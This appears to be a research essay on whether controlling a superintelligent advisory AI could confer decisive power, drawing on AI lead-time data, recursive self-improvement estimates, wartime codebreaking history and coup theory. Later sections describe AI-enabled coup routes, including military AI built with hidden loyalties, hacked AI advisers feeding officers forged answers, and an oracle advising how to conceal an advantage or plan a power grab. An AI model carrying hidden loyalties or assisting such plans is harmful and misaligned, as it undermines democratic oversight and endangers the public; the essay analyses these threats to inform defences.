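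If rivals notice, they can pool their resources. Suppose an oracle's advice makes each unit of its controller's resources m times as effective as anyone else's. To match all its rivals combined, the controller needs m = (1 − a)/a, where a is the controller's share of the world's resources. That means m is 19 for a 5% share and 3 for 25%.

The controller needs a smaller multiplier if the others fail to unite. If the controller has 5% of all resources and only a third of the rest is used in opposition, a multiplier of about 6.3 would be enough. Governments may disagree about how serious the threat is, or prefer to leave the burden of resisting it to others. An oracle could also advise its controller on which governments to buy off.

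Fox cited the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as examples of a decisive advantage, since a few hundred men twice defeated empires of millions. Others objected that the Spaniards had taken leaders hostage, brought diseases to which they were immune, and won over large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an advanced AI would have local help too, perhaps as a strategic adviser to one of several human factions. His point applies to an oracle's controller, who might join one coalition to defeat another. But the Spaniards also had soldiers and weapons, and disease happened to favor them greatly, so their success is weak evidence of what advice alone can do.

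A controller who relied on economic power would also have to deal with governments, which can change the rules. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a trading AI that gathered trillions of dollars for its masters, and another predicted that the world would sooner shut its stock markets and make buyers sign paperwork in person on the trading floor. Christiano similarly thought that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious consequences. This is a strong reason to doubt that a private company could become dominant through profits alone. It is a weaker reason if the controller is a powerful state, or has already taken over the state that would confiscate its assets.

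Rivals can also copy the leader's inventions. A competitor can buy one of the leader's batteries and take it apart, and even learning that a certain design works helps others decide where to look. But copying the oracle's results is much easier than copying the oracle, and a rival who reproduces last year's battery falls behind again when the oracle's controller releases the next one. The rival needs its own oracle to end the lead for good.

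### How long leads last

Commercial AI gives some idea of how soon that might happen. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines results from more than 50 tests into its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none is known to have held it for 100 days.

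These figures understate how long a company can stay ahead, because a company's new model often replaces its own old one. OpenAI's o1 replaced OpenAI's o1-mini in first place in December 2024, and the two models together led for 194 days. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, although some increases fall within the margin of error.

A second comparison is between closed models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The test was fairly lenient, since it counted an open model as caught up once the closed model was no longer significantly better. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI says the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps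 because their developers concentrate on the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their most capable models.

The gap between countries is somewhat wider. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

If an oracle's lead lasted only months, its controller could not become dominant through ordinary growth. An actor that started with 5% of world output would have to multiply its output about nineteenfold to pass half within seven months. A military breakthrough that the controller could deploy within months would be more dangerous.

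An oracle's lead may last longer than these for two reasons. AI companies sell their models to the public and lose employees to one another, so their methods spread. A government that kept its oracle secret could prevent much of that. The index also covers a period when people still did most of the research, which has begun to change.

### Research that speeds itself up

A lag of a few months matters little while progress is slow. If capability doubles every year, a rival four months behind has about 79% of the leader's capability, but if it doubles every month, the rival has about 6%. The lag also grows if only the leader speeds up. A leader who advances twice as fast as a rival adds a year of the rival's progress to the lead every year. An oracle that helps its controller build better oracles might therefore turn a brief lead into a lasting one.

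Whether this happens depends on how strongly each improvement helps to produce the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems can speed up progress without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. It distinguishes this from a feedback loop alone, which AI has had for a long time. Two of its authors explain in a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that they study whether to expect an acceleration so that they can forecast capabilities.

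*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of this feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. The resulting number, R, works much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

Suppose, as a simplification, that researchers would make one unit of progress per cycle without AI, and that each unit of progress in one cycle adds R units to the next. With R = 0.5, progress per cycle rises from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, and levels off at 2. With R = 1.1, it rises from 1 to 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6, and never levels off. An outsider who found that a laboratory was working at twice its old pace could not tell from that alone whether the pace would level off or keep rising. The paper warns that a system can become self-amplifying before any acceleration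 is visible, and that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification. Rivals might therefore learn too late that the leader was pulling away.

The best available evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conducting about fifteen interviews and studying internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too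 low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year, but it judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help.

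Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that a doubling of overall progress must reflect a much larger gain in research work, since AI assistance does not directly supply more chips or data. The bottleneck formula gives a similar result: if thinking takes up 60% of a project, it has to go six times faster for the whole project to go twice as fast.

OpenAI is seeing similar changes. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI concludes that humans are still central to AI development.

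Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That could be right, but the simplified model also gives a doubled pace for R = 0.5, where the speedup ends. It would take several more measurements to distinguish these two possibilities.

Outsiders cannot look for the answer in METR's data, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speedup risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If he is right, rivals who knew how the speedup worked could copy at least part of it, and a leader could delay them by keeping the causes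 secret. OpenAI's figures suggest that at least one competitor is speeding up as well, so Anthropic has probably sped up less relative to its rivals than relative to its own earlier pace.

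## What wartime codebreaking shows about an information advantage

No one has ever had a superintelligent adviser, but governments have sometimes read messages that their rivals believed were secret. Like an oracle's controller, such a government knows things that its rivals assume it can only guess. The history of wartime codebreaking gives some evidence about how much this knowledge is worth, how long the advantage lasts and what else its holder needs.

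### Reading diplomats' telegrams

On 16 January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram to his envoy in Mexico. Germany was about to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which might bring the United States into the First World War. In that case, the envoy was to offer Mexico an alliance and the chance to regain Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Codebreakers in Room 40, the British Admiralty's deciphering office, read the message.

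Britain wanted the Americans to see the Zimmermann telegram. But as Foreign Office historians explain in *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), handing it over would have revealed that Britain was intercepting telegrams. Germany might have changed its codes, and the Americans might have guessed, correctly, that Britain was reading their messages too.

*The Zimmermann Telegram*, an article in the US National Security Agency's *Cryptologic Quarterly*, describes how the British solved the problem. The German embassy in Washington had forwarded the message to Mexico City in an older code, with a new date and heading. A British contact in the Mexico City telegraph office obtained a copy of that version, so the text appeared to have leaked in Mexico. American officials then retrieved the coded original from a telegraph company in Washington, and an official at their London embassy deciphered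 it with keys from Room 40. President Wilson could truthfully say his own people had obtained it. A German inquiry blamed an unknown traitor, partly because the published text had no gaps, which seemed unlikely if someone had deciphered it without the codebook.

Zimmermann admitted that he had written the telegram, and the United States declared war on 6 April. But it had already broken off relations with Germany over the submarine campaign, and *The Zimmermann Telegram* says mounting losses at sea would very probably have brought it into the war eventually. Britain probably hastened a decision that Wilson was already close to making.

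During the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, American codebreakers learned how far Japan would compromise. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by proposing that the American, British and Japanese fleets of large warships should be in the ratio 10:10:6. Japan's delegates asked for 7 instead of 6. On 28 November the American "Black Chamber", a codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley, intercepted a cable from Tokyo telling the delegates to avoid a clash. It allowed them to accept 6.5, and then 6 if the powers froze or reduced their fortifications in the Pacific. In December, Japan accepted 6 in return for a freeze on fortifications.

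Knowing the other side's lowest acceptable offer can be very valuable. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a painting and knows only that the seller's minimum is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. If she can make only one offer, her best choice is $50. The seller accepts half the time, so her average gain is $25. If she could read the seller's letters and learn the minimum, she could offer exactly that amount every time and gain $50 on average.

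Hughes seems to have gained less than this. Markle (1985) points out in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* that Hughes had proposed the 10:6 ratio about two weeks before the crucial cable and hardly changed his plan afterwards. His ambassador in Tokyo was also telling him that the Japanese cabinet would not support an extreme demand. Markle concludes that the decrypts (deciphered messages) mostly confirmed decisions Hughes had already made. They probably made it easier for him to hold firm. He could also offer to forgo large new fortifications in the Pacific, which Congress was not going to pay for anyway.

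### Midway and the convoys

In war, the Americans used the same kind of knowledge to choose where to fight. By late May 1942 US Navy codebreakers had read enough Japanese traffic to learn that a large fleet would attack Midway, a small American base in the Pacific, in early June. To confirm that Midway was the target, which the Japanese called "AF", they had the base report by radio that its water plant had broken down. They then read a Japanese message saying that "AF" was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz sent his three available aircraft carriers to wait northeast of the island. On 4 June their aircraft fatally damaged four Japanese carriers, and the Americans lost one carrier in the battle.

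Without the decrypts, Nimitz would have had little chance of placing his ships so well at Midway. But he also needed carriers, trained pilots and luck. Japanese fighters and guns had shot down most of the American torpedo bombers before American dive bombers wrecked three Japanese carriers within minutes. Raymond Carr, reviewing a book by the military historian John Keegan in *The Spectator*, wrote that the battle could have gone either way and that American industrial power would have won the war in the end.

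The Battle of the Atlantic offers better evidence than any single battle because the Allies gained access to German submarine signals, lost it and regained it. Historians can therefore treat it as a natural experiment, an unplanned comparison between periods with and without the information. The intelligence the British got from important enemy ciphers, including those of the German Enigma machine, is now generally known as Ultra. Most of it came from Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre.

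*The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) gives shipping losses before and after Bletchley Park began reading the main cipher of German submarines (U-boats) in June 1941. Harry Hinsley had worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence. U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June. The Admiralty used the decrypts to send convoys around them, and the average fell to 120,000 tons a month from July to December. Hinsley cites a calculation that this saved about 350 ships, after allowing for the growing number of U-boats.

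In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats adopted a new cipher, which the Allies could not read until December. *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) examines what followed. Patrick Beesly and Kenneth Knowles had tracked U-boats for the British and American navies. Jürgen Rohwer, a German naval historian, calculated what share of convoys on the North Atlantic routes the U-boats found.

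| Period | Allied reading of U-boat signals | Convoys intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| June–August 1941 | Almost immediate | 4% |
| September–December 1941 | Short delays | 18% |
| July–December 1942 | None until December | 34% |
| January 1943 | Often immediate | 20% |

Only a few more U-boats operated on these routes in the second half of 1942 than a year earlier, so their number does not explain why the share of convoys they found almost doubled. When the Allies regained access to decrypts, the share fell again even though the average number of U-boats had risen from 24 to 40. This is good evidence that the decrypts made a large difference.

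It is harder to say how much of the rise in sinkings the blackout caused. The US Naval History and Heritage Command states that Atlantic convoy losses in the second half of 1942 were triple those of the same period in 1941, and attributes this only partly to the blackout. Losses were heavy earlier in 1942 because the U-boats had moved to the poorly defended American coast, where they hunted separately and sent few signals worth reading. Rohwer concluded that the blackout mattered little before July.

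The German navy's codebreakers were also reading the main Allied convoy cipher throughout 1942 and could read 80% of the messages by December, according to Keegan (2007) in *The Battle of the Atlantic*, an extract from his book *Intelligence in War*. Losing Ultra therefore harmed the Allies more than it would have if their own messages had been secure.

In February 1943, Germany and Britain could each read some of the other's orders. The Germans learned the position of convoy ON.166 and set a line of U-boats across its path. Bletchley Park read the order, and the Admiralty sent the convoy farther south. The Germans deciphered a new position and extended the line. Bletchley Park read that order too, but by then a U-boat had found the convoy. Fifteen ships sank over the next six days.

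The third part of the experiment, after access returned, gives the least clear evidence. In the first twenty days of March 1943, U-boats sank 40 of the 202 ships in four eastbound convoys. The Allies had briefly lost the ability to read the cipher again, but Hinsley attributes the crisis to there being too many U-boats to avoid. The Allies then began attacking the U-boats around the convoys. By May, losses had forced the U-boats to withdraw from the North Atlantic, and in the last four months of the year Allied shipping losses were less than a sixth of their March level.

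Hinsley credits Ultra alone for the success in routing convoys around the U-boats. But he calls it only one of the causes of the victory in 1943, which also required long-range aircraft to cover the middle of the ocean, better radar, small aircraft carriers, and equipment that located U-boats by their radio signals. Rohwer ranks Ultra above all the other causes and thinks the turning point would have come months later without it.

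The difference between 1941 and 1943 suggests that an answer is most useful when its holder already has the means to act on it. The Allies could change a convoy's course with a radio message and some extra fuel, but they did not have enough of the weapons needed to sink the submarine until 1943.

### When knowing was not enough

In May 1941 British commanders on Crete had excellent information but too little to fight with. Decrypts had given them the German plan to capture the island from the air. *The Battle for Crete* (2021) reports that they also learned the attack had been postponed from 17 to 20 May because the Germans were waiting for fuel, and that only General Bernard Freyberg and one other officer among the 35,000 Allied troops there knew where the information came from.

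Many of the defenders had just escaped from Greece without their heavy weapons, and they had almost no air support. The Germans captured the airfield at Maleme, flew in reinforcements and took Crete. Hinsley calls it a Pyrrhic victory because the German losses were so heavy, and he credits those losses partly to the decrypts.

Historians disagree about whether Freyberg could have held Crete. The troops he kept near the coast might have saved the airfield if he had moved them there. Some think he misread a decrypt and expected a large landing by sea. His son argued that he was forbidden to move the troops because doing so might have exposed the source. Under either explanation, Freyberg needed help interpreting the description of the enemy's plan, or permission to use it, as well as the correct description itself.

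Joseph Stalin had plenty of information before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, but he didn't believe it. His spies in Berlin and Tokyo warned him, and his border forces reported the German build-up. Stalin suspected that Britain wanted to draw him into the war, and German deception gave him other explanations for the troop movements. Five days before the invasion, he wrote an obscene dismissal on a report from a source in the German air force. Winston Churchill had also warned him in April, using information from Ultra, but attributed it to a "trusted agent" to protect the source, which hid the best reason for taking the warning seriously.

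Israeli intelligence made a similar mistake in 1973. Its leading analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had better long-range aircraft and missiles, and they mistook signs of an attack for exercises. Israel had also called up reserves that spring, at considerable cost, and no war had followed. A well-placed Egyptian source warned the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service on the night before the attack of 6 October. Israel began full mobilization only on the morning of the attack, a few hours before the Egyptian and Syrian armies moved. It drove them back after heavy losses.

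It can be reasonable to doubt a warning. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 5% chance of attack, and her source would warn her in 90% of cases where an attack was coming and 20% of cases where none was. After a warning, she should put the chance of attack at only about 19%. If the source raised false alarms in just 1% of the cases where no attack was coming, the figure would be about 83%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a long record of correct answers would matter so much to an oracle's controller, since a new oracle might be just as accurate and still be ignored.

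Sometimes officials fail to pass on good information, or a superior rejects it. Beesly describes two examples from the British navy. After the Battle of Jutland in 1916, Room 40 worked out the German fleet's route home, but the operations staff didn't see why this mattered and never told the British commander. In July 1942 the head of the navy, Admiral Dudley Pound, rejected an intelligence officer's correct judgment that the battleship *Tirpitz* was still in port. He ordered the Arctic convoy PQ 17 to scatter, and U-boats and aircraft destroyed most of it.

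Even a correctly read message may be out of date. Beesly says that decrypts more than 48 hours old were often useful only as background. In September 1943 the Allies routed two convoys using German orders that had taken five days to decipher. The Germans had changed those orders after two days.

### The exploitation dilemma

Using secret information can also reveal that you have it, a problem often called the exploitation dilemma. A navy that sinks every submarine it can locate will soon make the enemy wonder how it finds them, and if the enemy changes its cipher, the navy may no longer be able to find them.

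Acting on intelligence is worthwhile if V > pL, where V is the immediate value of acting, L is the value of continued access, and p is the amount by which acting raises the chance of losing that access. Suppose an attack would save ten ships, and continued access would save 350, the number in Hinsley's estimate for 1941. The attack should go ahead only if it raises the chance of losing access by less than about 3 percentage points.

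A cover story lowers p by giving the enemy another explanation. In the Mediterranean, the British flew reconnaissance aircraft over Italian supply convoys they had already located from decrypts. The crews saw the aircraft and blamed them for the attacks that followed. In the Atlantic, as Knowles explains in the 1977 papers, the Americans used Ultra to attack U-boats only when they also had a sighting or a bearing from direction-finding stations, which could serve as cover.

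They sometimes stretched this rule. Once they attacked a group of U-boats refuelling in a remote part of the South Atlantic, with only a doubtful aircraft sighting and a partial bearing to explain how they had known. The head of the British tracking room signalled, "Too true to be good." A surviving U-boat commander questioned the security of the cipher, but his superiors trusted it and took no action.

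In principle, the Germans could have discovered the secret from statistics. Suppose they knew that their patrols would normally intercept 34% of convoys, but only 4% if the Allies were reading their orders. Ten convoys in a row escaping detection would then be about 42 times as likely if the Allies were reading the orders. But there were many other possible explanations, such as spies, radar or bad luck, and German experts repeatedly assured their commanders that the cipher was unbreakable. The Germans did worry enough to make several changes to the cipher, and the Allies were fortunate that the changes did not go further.

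Secrecy also reduces the value of the information. Only three people at the headquarters that directed American antisubmarine operations in the Atlantic handled Ultra, and the commanders at sea did not know it existed. People who don't know about a source can't judge how far to trust it or suggest new questions for it, but each person who does know can expose it. After the US government closed the Black Chamber in 1929, Yardley was short of money and published a book about its work, including its reading of Japanese cables during the Washington conference.

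The longest-lasting known case involved a Swiss company, Crypto AG, which sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020, *The Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so the agencies could read customers' messages. The Germans withdrew in the early 1990s, but the CIA continued until 2018.

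The operation survived several close calls. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan publicly described intercepted Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin nightclub, which gave other customers a reason to suspect their machines. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months. The operation did not give access to every country's messages, because the Soviet Union and China were never customers.

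The Crypto AG case shows that an information advantage can last for decades if the other side does not know about it. Historians probably have a distorted sample of such advantages, because they can study only the ones that eventually became public. The British government kept Ultra secret until the 1970s, so for about thirty years even good accounts of the war described Ultra's effects without mentioning Ultra.

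### How much did Ultra change the war?

Hinsley thought Ultra shortened the war but did not win it. Britain survived until the summer of 1941 with little help from it, and as far as he knew the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives with none. He thought the Allies were going to win anyway once the United States had joined them. But he also thought that without Ultra the Normandy invasion of June 1944 might have had to wait until 1946. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* records his view that the war would certainly have lasted a year longer, and perhaps two.

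He reached this estimate by considering what would have happened without Ultra. General Erwin Rommel would have taken Egypt in the summer of 1942, delaying the Allied conquest of North Africa by at least a year. The U-boats would have sunk more of the ships and supplies that the invasion needed. The invasion itself succeeded so narrowly that Hinsley thought it would have failed, or been impossible, without accurate knowledge of where the German divisions were. By 1945 Germany would also have had stronger coastal defenses, jet aircraft and much better submarines.

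Each step is plausible, but together they estimate how long one invasion would have been delayed, not Germany's defeat. The Soviet army was already advancing from the east, and the United States had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945. Rohwer suggested that the war might have ended with a bomb on Berlin. Hinsley acknowledged that nobody could say what would have happened on the eastern front or what the Allies would have decided about the bomb. His figure of one to two years is therefore best read as a careful judgment about the western campaign.

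Keegan argued in *Intelligence in War* that, in the end, "it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts." He cited Crete, where determined German paratroopers beat defenders who knew they were coming, and Midway, where the Americans knew where the Japanese would be but still had to sink their ships. He also noted that some of the worst convoy battles of early 1943 took place while the British were often reading Enigma without delay.

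In *Intelligence in War*, a review of the book in a CIA journal, Warner replied that no working historian of intelligence believed otherwise. The historian David Kahn had already called intelligence a secondary factor in war. Warner's more important objection was that Keegan left out the intelligence that national leaders use to set policy. The Zimmermann telegram affected which countries would fight, though it did not help anyone win a battle. A reviewer for the Hoover Institution complained that Keegan's conclusions did not follow from his own findings.

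Hinsley and Keegan disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Keegan asked what decides a battle and Hinsley asked how much longer the war would have lasted without Ultra. Information can shorten a war by a year without deciding a battle, by helping commanders use their forces better. Hinsley himself thought that Ultra mattered less at the Battle of Alamein than the British advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft. Ultra seems to have been most valuable when the two sides were fairly evenly matched, or when commanders could act on it with little effort, as with the convoys of 1941.

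### From codebreaking to an oracle

An oracle's controller would face many of the same difficulties. Subordinates might not believe an answer, officials might fail to pass it on, and a good answer might arrive too late. A controller with weak forces could know exactly what was coming and still lose, as Freyberg did.

But codebreakers supplied only facts that the enemy had chosen to send by radio or telegraph. They learned nothing from orders sent by land line, and they left others to decide what to do. Freyberg could have asked an oracle how to defend Crete with the troops he had, or whether to evacuate them before the attack. In 1941, the Allies could have asked for better designs for the radar they needed in 1943. Keegan's distinction between force and forethought would then become less clear, because answers could help create the force. But forces take years to build and train, so the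 controller would have to consult the oracle early.

The exploitation dilemma would also change, because an oracle's controller would lose less by being discovered. The Germans could stop the Allies from reading their signals by changing a cipher. A government that discovered a rival's oracle could guard its own data more carefully, but the oracle could still design weapons and make plans. The controller would still have good reasons for secrecy, since other governments might attack or race to build their own oracle.

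An oracle could also help its controller hide the advantage. The controller could ask which cover story a particular rival would believe, how many successes would still look like luck, or how to spread inventions among several laboratories so that none of them stood out. The officers who protected Ultra had to make such judgments from experience. However, it is easier to disguise how a navy found a submarine than to hide a new weapons factory or an economy growing at ten times the normal rate.

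The dilemma restrains people only while they have future access to protect. In the inequality above, when L is large, a small gain is not worth much risk. But a controller confident that one more operation would bring complete dominance would care much less about being discovered afterwards, and might use everything at once.

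## Seizing power inside a state with superhuman advice

An oracle's controller might want to overpower domestic rivals as well as foreign ones. A president might want to escape the limits set by courts and parliament, a security chief might want to replace the president, and the head of an AI company might want unelected power over the government. Because they would already be inside the country they wanted to control, they would need armies and factories less than a foreign conqueror would, but they would need the cooperation of the people around them much more.

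### Why rulers need followers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, work slowly, resign or talk to a journalist. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from this dependence, which spreads power under any form of government. The authors think mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to be too.

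A plotter does not need every soldier's help. Small forces have sometimes taken power because the rest of the army stood aside. The outcome depends heavily on officers outside the plot, who must suddenly decide whether to resist it.

### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing power*, Naunihal Singh studied these decisions using 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. According to Orbach's review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), most of the officers he interviewed in Ghana said that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they joined the side they expected to win. Singh rejected the idea that the stronger side wins a coup, as in a battle, or that the more popular side wins, as in an election among officers.

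Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each person's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. Suppose an officer thinks that a coup will succeed with probability p. She gains b if she backs a successful coup, loses c if she backs a failed one, and loses d if she opposes one that succeeds. Taking part also costs her x in guilt, whatever the result. She should join if

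p > (c + x) / (b + c + d).

Suppose b = 2, c = 10 and d = 3. An officer with no strong views (x = 0) joins if she puts the chance of success above 67%. The threshold is 53% for a sympathizer with x = −2 and 80% for a mild opponent with x = 2. All three stay out if everyone expects the coup to fail, and all three join if everyone expects it to succeed. Only officers with x of 5 or more would refuse whatever the odds.

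The chance of success depends in turn on how many officers join, so a coup can succeed because officers expect it to. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, Singh said that plotters usually claim to be in charge before they are, because commanders who believe the claim will help make it true. A public announcement works better than a rumor because it creates common knowledge, meaning each officer hears it and knows the others have too.

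In Singh's account of the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but the supporters convinced the public and the army that officers were deserting the coup in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and called off an attack on the parliament.

Reviewers found the theory useful but doubted that expectations explain so much. Sutton (2016), in the review *Seizing Power*, pointed out that the statistical support came from only two patterns: coups succeed more often when higher-ranking officers lead them and when earlier coups in the same country succeeded. Senior officers may succeed more often because they command more troops. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz noted that the plotters in a Ghanaian coup of 1967 controlled the messages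 but failed when loyal middle-ranking officers arrested them. She also suggested that plotters may be able to send a convincing message only if the government has already lost its legitimacy.

Orbach objected that seven of Singh's eight case studies came from Ghana, and that ideology matters more than Singh allowed. In February 1936, rebel officers in Tokyo lost their remaining support after the emperor, whom soldiers regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down. In the inequality above, such an order raises x for every officer. It also lowers p, because each officer knows the others are now less willing to join. Ideology can therefore decide a coup partly by changing what officers expect of one another.

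### What better forecasts and messages would change

A plotter has to find out whom he can trust. Suppose he needs ten accomplices, and each person he approaches has a 10% chance of reporting him. The chance that nobody reports him is about 35%. If an oracle helped him choose ten people who each had only a 1% chance of reporting him, that chance would rise to about 90%. A ruler could use the same kind of forecast to identify people likely to resist him and move them to harmless posts.

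But in a coordination game like a coup, a person's loyalty depends on what others do. If the first of ten officers will act alone, the second will join once one other has acted, the third once two have, and so on, all ten end up joining. If the second officer instead waits for two others, the first acts alone and the coup fails. An oracle that was slightly wrong about that one officer would wrongly predict whether the coup succeeds. The controller could ask for a plan that allowed for surprises, but people who fail at a coup seldom get a second chance.

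An oracle could also write a better announcement than any human speechwriter, but much of an announcement's effect depends on who makes it. Singh observed that people believe a general who appears in person and claims power, because he would be unlikely to take that risk unless he expected to succeed. Sending each officer a private message designed to win her over would not be enough either, because she might be persuaded and still not know what the others had heard.

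Officers' expectations of one another can also protect a ruler. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models an army whose officers want to join a coup only if others do. Once the regime has survived for a while, they may never rebel, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to do nothing. If officers believed their ruler's oracle could identify plotters, they might not rebel even if the oracle was often wrong.

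### Which AI-enabled coups need an agent

Forethought considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and identifies three risk factors for coups. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into AI systems that a government or army later uses. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

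All three appear in a scenario about Nathan Reeves, the fictional head of a national AI project. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He then follows the advice of a system that nobody else can consult and has every later generation of AI built with a hidden loyalty to him. The army deploys these systems without detecting the loyalty, and when Reeves disagrees with the president's foreign policy, his robots surround the White House. An oracle could have given Reeves the advice, but he would still have needed a force to surround the White House.

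The same question, whether the plan needs AI that acts, separates the report's main routes to power.

| Route to power | Who or what carries it out | What an oracle could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A leader commands military AI designed to obey him | Robots | Political advice on getting the army to adopt it |
| A developer uses a hidden loyalty in military AI | Robots | Technical advice |
| Someone hacks military AI | Robots already in service | Technical advice |
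| Someone secretly builds a private force | Automated factories and robots | Weapon designs |
| Officers stage a conventional coup | Human soldiers | Forecasts of loyalty, messages |
| A leader gradually removes the checks on his power | Officials, judges and voters | Most of the planning |

An oracle alone would be of little use for the routes to power that rely on robots. A controller who tried to build a private force without robots would need human workers, any of whom might inform on him. A conventional coup and the gradual removal of checks on power require no AI agents, but they require people to go along with them.

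In another scenario, plotters hack an AI adviser that most officers consult and make it tell them all that a coup already has broad support. This creates the expectations Singh describes, but without any robots. A truthful oracle would not give that answer, but its controller could show the officers a forged answer.

An oracle replaces advisers, who are often the first to hear of a plan, but it does not replace soldiers or clerks. A president who asks government lawyers how to stay in office after her term ends gives each of them a chance to object or warn somebody. If she asks an oracle, the only other person who hears the question may be an operator, who can do little unless some rule allows him to refuse. So she could plan without anyone refusing to help, but the people she needed to carry out the plan could still refuse. She could also ask the oracle for the plan that needed the fewest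 people willing to break the law.

The head of a company would depend on other people even more than a president would, because he commands no soldiers or police. If he had an oracle but no robots, he would have to win over or deceive people inside the state.

Forethought recommends training AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, auditing it for hidden loyalties, and securing it even against senior executives. It also recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and divide command over it. To prevent exclusive access, it suggests making strategic advice public where possible, and otherwise sharing it with auditors, employees and politicians from several parties.

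Dividing command over robots would do nothing to restrain whoever controls an oracle. Training the oracle to refuse to help plotters would work only partly, because an ordinary lobbyist might also ask how to win over legislators. The authors acknowledge that some misuse would show only over many sessions, and they recommend that AI projects record and review how people use their systems. They also concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. But they think many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, so even removable protections could prevent some attempts.

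### How well AI persuades people

A leader who expects resistance might try to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political for comparison.

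| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

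AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to the length and speed of human replies, AI did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's minds more, whether or not the claims were true, and participants largely couldn't tell which claims were accurate.

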